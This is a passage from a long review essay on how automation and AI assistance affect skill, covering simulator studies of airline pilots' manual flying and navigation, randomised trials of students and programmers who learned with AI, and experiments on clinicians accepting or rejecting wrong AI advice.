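The differences during arrival and approach could have been due to chance. The missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, was the exception. Pilots on raw data missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 when they had the flight director and automatic thrust. The researchers judged control skills "mostly intact", which is fair for the calmer arrival and approach but overstates how well pilots flew the missed approach.

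The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to find their way with charts and radio beacons. All but one of the 16 could tune a beacon and all but one could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four missed a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

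The last test most closely resembles the task of catching a machine's error. The researchers made instruments give false readings and secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off altitude or heading, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
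| One heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| Every airspeed display wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Pilots almost always noticed the fault, but they had more trouble reaching an independent answer and acting on it in time. When the altimeter was faulty, all five pilots who did not look at another one strayed off altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the controls shook to warn of a stall. After the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots went on to set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

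### Wandering thoughts and the limits of 16 pilots

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. During the control tests, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% with hand control and the flight director, and 7% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more did not make more errors in controlling the aircraft, but they made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

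The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces. But they measured how much pilots' thoughts wandered on a single day, not over the years in which skill might have faded. A pilot who was tired or bored that day could have lost focus and made mistakes without having lost any skill. The estimates are also imprecise because the study had only 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the navigation result runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.83.

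The experiment provides even weaker evidence on whether practice helps. Pilots reported their own practice, and the published survey results only separate those who practised "at least sometimes" from the rest. Eleven did so with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two with both off. Comparing those two with the other 14 could hardly reveal a benefit from practising without either system. Nobody practised navigating by beacon, so no comparison was possible for that skill. Seven pilots said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument faults in recurrent training, yet they handled the faults no better than the others, possibly because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures.

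No one had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how good they once were. All 16 remembered considerable early training in raw-data flying and beacon navigation. The results show that experienced pilots navigated poorly without the computer. It is reasonable to infer that they had lost an earlier skill, and the older experiments on forgetting support this.

### Simulator tests that found weaker hand-flying

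Other researchers compared pilots who differed in recent practice and found clearer losses in control skills. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline straight after their periodic licence check. They flew an approach on raw data with one engine shut down and a shifting crosswind, then had to abandon the landing. An examiner rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak, although none had failed the licence check.

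Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed, after allowing for total hours). Recent practice explains about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held airspeed. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some would have appeared significant by chance, but the airspeed result was the strongest. Years spent on older, less automated aircraft made some difference to how pilots moved the controls but not to how accurately they flew.

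Good pilots may choose to fly by hand more often, which would produce the same correlation even if practice had no effect. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues reduced this problem in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. The airline selected pilots at random and rostered them for the test, so almost none were volunteers. In the previous 30 days, the 27 long-haul captains had made an average of 3.4 landings, and the 30 short-haul first officers had made an average of 16.6.

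Seven captains and two first officers broke the limits pilots must stay within in a licensing test. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was more than twice that of the first officers. All of them had four simulator sessions a year, which evidently did not close the gap. But the captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. In their latest simulator sessions, they had worked more on command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

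*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups, captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets, to separate the effects of rank and type of flying. Fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots doing worse, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. Age or seniority is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, including the aircraft they fly.

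These findings conflict less with the NASA experiment than they seem to. NASA counted only large errors, whereas the other researchers measured every deviation from the ideal path and so could detect a decline too small to cross NASA's thresholds. The engine failure in Ebbatson's test also made the flying harder. NASA's volunteers may have been better than average, and almost none practised on raw data, so the experiment had no well-practised group for comparison. When the NASA pilots did struggle with control, they mainly had trouble with speed, as did Ebbatson's less-practised pilots.

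Control and thinking are also harder to separate than the NASA results suggest. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that when they fly by hand, they use a mental model of how the aircraft will respond, which lets them act before an error grows. Poor airspeed control could therefore reflect a weaker mental model as much as weaker physical skill.

Puentes (2011), in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, compared incident reports from pilots of traditional and highly automated aircraft and found no significant difference in unstable approaches flown by hand. But pilots file these reports voluntarily, and Puentes concluded that the reports cannot reveal differences in manual skill, so the simulator tests are much better evidence.

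### From flight computers to AI

The flight management computer is the closest example in these experiments to an AI that takes over judgment. It works out where the aircraft is and what comes next, which the NASA pilots struggled to do without it. But this judgment is narrow, because the chart gives one correct heading, while a doctor choosing between two diagnoses has to weigh uncertain evidence. The pilot results make it plausible that diagnostic reasoning also fades when a machine does it, but they can't show how quickly. The monthly rates from the 2025 meta-analysis can't show this either, because they come from skills with a physical component.

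Working with AI also differs from a layoff, because the person still sees every case. A radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the software's marks practises the whole task, while one who looks at the marks first may mostly practise agreeing or disagreeing with them. If the NASA researchers are right that paying close attention to what the automation is doing preserves the skill, the radiologist who reads the scan first should keep more of it. None of the experiments with pilots tested this directly, because none assigned people to different ways of working with the automation.

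They also tested each pilot only once. Ebbatson proposed following pilots as they moved from older aircraft to highly automated ones, which would show whether the same people got worse. A hospital could do this with its doctors if it tests them before introducing an AI tool.

Even that would not detect never-skilling. The NASA researchers based their advice on pilots who had mastered manual flying early in their careers, and warned that their findings might not hold if airlines cut back that early training.

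## Trials of people who learn with AI and are tested without it

To find out how having AI from the first lesson affects learning, researchers take people who lack a skill, let a random half of them learn it with AI, then give everyone the same test without AI. Simulator tests of experienced pilots can't show this effect. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in ability and motivation on average, so a clear difference in scores is probably due to the AI. More than a dozen trials now follow this design, mostly with school pupils, students and programmers using language models. There is less evidence on doctors in training, and the studies that followed trainee endoscopists after the AI was removed did not randomise them.

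### Why the AI has to be off during the test

*Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial of trainees who used computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks growths during a colonoscopy. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a type of precancerous growth), was 13 percentage points higher than that of trainees without the software. But the software was running when the researchers measured this, so the result doesn't show whether the trainees became better at spotting growths or only looked where the software pointed. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of trials up to May 2026, also compares colonoscopies with and without the software.

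Oettl and colleagues cite a radiology study as evidence that AI can improve trainees' skills. Residents who used an AI tool to score lung disease on chest X-rays made fewer errors and agreed with each other 22% more. These results show only how well the residents read X-rays with the tool's help.

Employers can easily make this mistake too, because their records show what people produce with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* argues that it is much easier to tell from such data how people use their existing skills than whether they are forming new ones.

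The comparison group also has to work without AI, which is hard to enforce. In a pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without such checks, a trial can miss a real effect because both groups have used AI.

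### Trials in which learners did worse on their own

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practise mathematics in one of three ways. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model (GPT-4) with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. In the table, the score for each chatbot group is the average score of pupils without a chatbot plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

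| Way of practising | Score on practice problems | Score on the exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots were better than the textbook. On the exam, however, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and GPT Tutor made no detectable difference. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

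GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so pupils might have learned wrong methods from it (mis-skilling). Bastani and colleagues tested this by matching each exam problem to the similar practice problem. Exam scores were not clearly worse where the chatbot had made more reasoning errors, so the researchers concluded that pupils had mainly relied on it to solve the problems for them. The estimates are imprecise, but later experiments show that learners can do worse even when the AI is always right.

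In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had been given the correct solutions. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had not.

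Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people weak at fractions could meet that cutoff with the AI's help. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they screened everyone with a pretest before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but the difference in the second was too small to be conclusive.

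These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly and could skip questions without penalty. The lower scores could therefore reflect a brief loss of patience as well as weaker learning. A doctor whose software has just failed has much stronger reasons to keep trying.

Shen and Tamkin's main trial involved a skill that people learn at work. Its 52 participants all had more than a year's experience with the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone took a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, and the AI group scored 4.15 points out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations) lower than the other group. The AI group had not completed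 the tasks significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and diagnosing faults in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, and this extra practice at working out why something had failed plausibly explains the wider gap. People who oversee AI need that skill most when its output is wrong.

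In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts (2026)*, novice programmers built an application with unrestricted help from AI, and the researchers then planted a fault in the code. The application still appeared to work under ideal conditions. When the novices tried to troubleshoot it, they concentrated on the visible buttons and neglected the code that fetched the data, where the fault was.

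In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a small web game with either a coding agent, which edits the program directly, or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did little better, even though they started from better code. No group worked entirely without AI, so the trial compares two kinds of AI help.

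It also shows how AI can hide a lack of skill from an examiner. When they used the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but understood it less well.

### Why undergraduates learned more with ChatGPT

A plain chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations.

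Some of that gain may have come from cheating, because students who had been allowed ChatGPT broke the test rules more often. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduced the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody broke the rules in a second test a week later, when the ChatGPT group was still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations). Graders also gave higher ratings to the essays that the ChatGPT group then wrote without AI. Both later differences suggest real learning, but either could be due to chance.

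Differences in people's goals may explain much of the conflict with the other trials. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and based part of their pay on performance. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. The practice problems counted towards the Turkish pupils' final grades, as the exam did, which gave the pupils a reason to ask the chatbot for answers. None of these researchers randomized the incentives, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, residents who use AI to get through a long list of patients may learn less from it than residents who use it to study.

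The tasks also differed. People can learn what gene editing is from a good explanation, but they need practice to learn to solve equations, and they don't get it when a chatbot solves the equations for them.

Differences in study time are another reason not to expect the same gain everywhere. Both groups at Middlebury spent almost the same time on the task, but the group with ChatGPT spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)* examines records from mathematics students before and after generative AI became available. Unsupervised students began to spend less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve, but supervised students did not. Retention of the material, measured in supervised tests without AI, also declined. Nobody assigned these students to use or avoid AI, so other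 changes over the years could have contributed.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other randomised trials that tested learners without AI. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many of those trials used AI that the researchers had restricted or adapted for teaching, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots.

Two newer trials of AI tutoring also produced favourable results, though both have limitations. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation (2026)* compared a tutoring platform called Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Pupils offered Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the final test. However, 31% of the 929 pupils who started did not take the final test, and more of these came from the comparison group. *StudentBench (2026)*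 found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. It had no group that practised without a tutor, so some or all of the gain in both groups could have come from working through the problems.

### Answers, hints and feedback after an attempt

AI that gives an answer can replace the learner's effort, while AI that asks questions or gives hints leaves them some of the work. The best evidence on whether this difference matters comes from experiments that gave people the same underlying AI but randomly steered some of them towards using it as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish one.

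| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later test scores, compared with unsteered use |
|---|---|
| Instructions telling the AI to withhold answers (the Turkish trial) | +0.18 standard deviations |
| Written guidance for learners | +0.22 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor with built-in teaching support | No clear difference |
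| Written guidance for learners, in another experiment | No rise in exam scores |

Tutoring did better in four of the six experiments, so the distinction has some support. But these experiments compare one way of using AI with another. In the Turkish trial, the gain of 0.18 came from avoiding the harm GPT Base did, and pupils with GPT Tutor did no better than pupils with textbooks. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, which GPT Base lacked, so the trial can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy.

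Comparisons between people who chose to use AI differently show larger differences but are less reliable. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers using the assistant and grouped them by how they used it. The groups that asked for explanations or worked things out for themselves, 12 people in all, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. The groups that relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, another 12 people, averaged between 24% and 39%. Some groups had only two to four members, and more motivated people may have chosen to ask for explanations.

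Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how much people's choices about using AI can distort a comparison. People who said they had used the AI mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people who had the AI available and said they had not used it solved 89%, against 77% in the group that never had access. Neither group had used AI, so the 12-point gap probably reflects prior differences between people who choose not to use it and people in general. The groups had scored about the same on the pretest, but it consisted of three easy problems, which measured ability only crudely and did not measure determination.

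*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* partly addresses this problem by varying the cost of requesting help with logic puzzles. Lowering the cost led people to ask for more help. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, but they too had chosen to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference.

In the fraction experiments, everyone who submitted a wrong answer then saw the correct solution, with or without AI. The comparison group therefore always had to try first, while the AI group could get the solution before trying. The comparison group scored better on the final problems, possibly because feedback helps more after a learner has committed to an answer. A direct test would give everyone the same AI feedback and vary only whether it came before or after their attempt.

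Together, the trials give good reason to stop learners from simply getting answers from AI, but much weaker reason to expect that an AI tutor will leave them more skilled than ordinary practice would.

### How long the differences last

Most of these trials tested people within minutes of removing the AI, which is too soon to show whether professionals will still have a skill when they need it months later. Even among the Middlebury students who studied without AI, scores fell from 56.9% to 50.0% in a week.

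The gap between groups can also change with time. Contractor and Reyes classified about 9% of the students who used ChatGPT, roughly six people, as having it do the work for them. These students' first essays, written with AI, scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without it. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they had no advantage. Six people are too few to measure the drop precisely, but their results show that work done with AI can be a poor measure of what someone has learned.

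Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. All of them first attempted problems with an AI that adapted to their answers, and then received ordinary teaching. The researchers randomly assigned them to repeated self-testing that adapted to each student, self-testing on a fixed plan, or self-directed study with AI support. How much they retained depended on the structure of this later practice. Because everyone had used AI at the start, the experiment can't show whether they would have remembered more or less without it.

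### Doctors and other professionals in training

Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, told Cottingham in July 2026 that nobody had yet done the research needed for a clean, matched comparison of how AI affects trainees' skills. Two studies of endoscopists come closest, because both measured performance after the software was removed.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. Each had performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their next 1,000 colonoscopies, done without the software, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier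 to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

This is encouraging, but the comparison is weaker than one might expect from 6,000 patients. The researchers used existing records, and the trainees had not been randomly assigned. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' adenoma detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so two groups of three trainees could easily differ by five percentage points for reasons unrelated to their training.

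The software may also have had an unintended effect on the trainees' technique. Those who had trained with it took about 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the colonoscope, the stage when doctors inspect the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues think these trainees had learned to look more carefully because of the frequent alerts. More careful inspection could explain part of the higher detection rate, but withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

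Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often a colonoscopy found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is closely related to the adenoma detection rate but easier to record. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Adjusting for differences between patients and doctors almost eliminated the remaining gain over the first phase. The six experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase.

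Pedersen and colleagues concluded that using the software had neither improved nor damaged unaided skill. For the less experienced doctors, the results are also consistent with a sizeable fall, to as low as about 27%, or a sizeable rise, to as high as about 39%. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

The study also can't rule out never-skilling. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months between the first and last phases, and they might have improved in that time if they had practised without the software. No comparison group did so, so it is unclear whether these doctors missed out on learning or had already stopped improving.

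For manual procedures, researchers often test AI teaching in simulators. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* is a meta-analysis of randomised trials with medical students, residents and nursing students. It covers AI feedback given during or after a procedure, chatbots and simulated patients. The comparison groups range from trainees taught by an expert to trainees given written materials. An average across such different trials can't show whether an AI tutor is as good as a surgeon at the trainee's side. The outcomes also include procedure time, but a trainee could get faster while handling tissue less carefully, so trials need to measure technique separately.

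Most of the evidence on medical students and language models is about case-based teaching. *AI-Powered Problem- and Case-based Learning in Medical and Dental Education* reports one study in which students with an AI tutor scored about as well on clinical reasoning as students with a human tutor. In another, students using LearnGuide, a tool built on ChatGPT, outscored conventionally taught students by 1.34 standard deviations. That effect is about seven times the average in the studies Contractor and Reyes pooled, so the study needs repeating before a medical school relies on the result.

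*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a year-long study of 372 senior medical students who used AI under supervision on the wards. The students who engaged more with AI rated their own critical thinking higher afterwards. The Turkish pupils were wrong about how much they had learned, which is a good reason to distrust such ratings.

Professionals who already know their field may gain more from AI than beginners do. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. In Shen and Tamkin's study, experienced programmers also scored lower on average after learning with AI, but they were new to Trio, whereas the senior lawyers were doing familiar work.

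The 14 trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled cover mathematics, coding, languages, economics, medicine, and science and engineering, but not flying or military planning. Their own experiment is the most relevant to an officer who uses a chatbot to research and write a staff college paper, because the task is much the same. It is far less relevant to a student pilot, who has to learn by handling the aircraft.

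## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI advice

Researchers test whether people catch an AI's mistakes by leaving the AI on and giving people wrong advice, often with errors the researchers planted. People have to reject false alarms and wrong answers, and find anything important that the AI fails to flag. All but one of the experiments below come from medicine.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

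In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard description of the findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

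| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups scored almost the same, so a supervisor who saw only those cases could not have told a novice from a veteran. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group did much better than the other two. Its members averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Nobody read the images without suggestions, so the table compares good advice with bad advice but can't show how much worse bad advice is than none.

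The planted error rate also limits how well the result applies to clinics. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Radiologists who see errors that often have reason to become suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share in a clinic, where errors are rare. Or they might catch a larger share there, because missed errors would affect real patients.

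The system's error rate matters even more for whether the radiologists' overrides improve overall accuracy. The very experienced group rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. On these figures, they would rate about 71% of the 40 test images correctly, barely better than the 70% they would get by accepting every suggestion. The inexperienced group would get only about 62% right. If the system erred 5% of the time and the very experienced radiologists behaved the same way, they would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the system.

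### Cancers that the AI did not flag

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software misses a cancer. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Because the same people read the same images with and without AI, this experiment measures harm more directly than the mammogram experiment with planted suggestions.

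When the software wrongly marked something harmless, readers still did better with it than alone. Across the 14 cases of this kind, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three prompts. The prompts' low suspicion scores, 10% to 35%, may have reassured them. Readers may have become less willing to recall women when the software showed little suspicion, which would explain both the cancers they missed and the healthy women they cleared.

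Readers fixed their eyes on points in the missed-cancer images slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it). This change is small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points in sensitivity, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless. In an earlier eye-tracking study that RSNA (2025) describes, AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. Both results are plausible if the software's marks draw attention towards the cancers it finds and away from those it misses.

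All ten readers worked unaided first, so some of the change could come from the six-week gap or from having seen the cases before. The researchers had also filled the test with errors. In ordinary screening, missed cancers are rare enough that the software's benefits could outweigh this harm, and the best evidence suggests they do. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If AI had caused many misses, more cancers would have come to light between screenings, but these were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

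### Persuasive explanations and citations

Unlike a mark on an image, a language model's answer can come with reasons, even when it is wrong. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 25 multiple-choice questions modelled on the US licensing exam to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. The researchers randomly gave them correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. A news report on the trial, *Study* (Solan, 2026), gives the scores.

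| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 3) | Wrong answers that matched the one the misleading explanation promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Students chose the promoted wrong answer about 64% of the time with the misleading explanation, compared with about 20% with no explanation. They also became more confident with either kind of explanation. Students who received misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they couldn't tell from their confidence when to ask for help.

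Teng and colleagues concluded that false explanations hurt more than correct ones help. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence of harm. Correct explanations raised scores by only two points, far less than they should have if students simply deferred to the AI. The correct explanations may have pointed less clearly to one option than the misleading ones did. The questions were also too hard for these students. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, so the students without explanations had little knowledge to help them resist a bad argument.

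Citations can similarly mislead qualified doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with CORA, a language model that retrieves and cites medical sources. The physicians answered each question, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians abandoned their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and in two of the 25 where they saw no support.

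Checking sources is a common remedy for invented facts, but it protected the physicians only when they could see that a source did not support the answer. The physicians themselves judged how well the sources supported CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated the sources more generously, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

### When people reject correct advice

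People also lose accuracy when they reject correct AI advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations.

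Later trials found larger gains. The research digest NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 92 physicians made better decisions about tests and treatment with GPT-4 than with conventional resources alone. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested doctors in Pakistan in 2024 and 2025, and those with a language model scored far higher than those without one. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found an even larger gain among students who used ChatGPT-4o.

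| People tested | Score without AI | Score with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 58 physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| 68 students on rheumatology cases | 32.4% | 77.5% | lower than students with AI |
| 46 dermatology physicians with CORA (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

The first two rows give scores for diagnostic reasoning, and the others give the share of correct answers. The last figure for AI alone is calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts. People who started with low scores gained the most, which explains some of the difference between the early trial and the later ones. In three of the four trials, the AI alone still did better than people who could use it. The rheumatology students are an encouraging exception, but each solved only three cases.

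*AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 that also found clinicians were more accurate on average when they used language models. The effect varied widely with the model, the study design and the type of case. The average effect may be too high because of publication bias (researchers and journals publish favourable results more readily).

In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They therefore got 36 fewer right answers than they would have by always following CORA. They corrected 34% of wrong outputs and rejected 10% of right ones, compared with 60% and 2% for the illustrative skilled person in the override formula.

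The physicians were answering exam-style questions without a patient to examine, so this does not mean they should have accepted all of CORA's advice. They did much better with CORA than alone, changing 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

A study of real patients found a similar balance between helpful and harmful changes. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* measured how AI changed inexperienced residents' diagnoses of children's X-rays. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandon a right one in 1.5%. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100. The software's own errors misled the residents, so the result does not depend on how many errors researchers chose to plant.

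### Answering before or after seeing the AI

A person who answers before seeing the AI's advice has an independent judgment to compare with it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answering first helps people catch the AI's errors. The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, and 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Some participants, chosen at random, answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. The others saw the suggestion from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the researchers hid the suggestion.

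Both physicians and the public did worse on cases where the AI was wrong if they had seen its suggestion first. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), as published in *Nature Medicine*, concludes that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), makes a stronger claim, that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came before their own answer.

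People can also anchor on their own answers. In the CORA experiment, everyone answered before seeing CORA's answer. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician did not adopt the right answer in 61 of 171 cases. Because no group saw CORA's answer first, the experiment can't show whether that order would have reduced these errors, or whether it would also have led physicians to accept more wrong answers.

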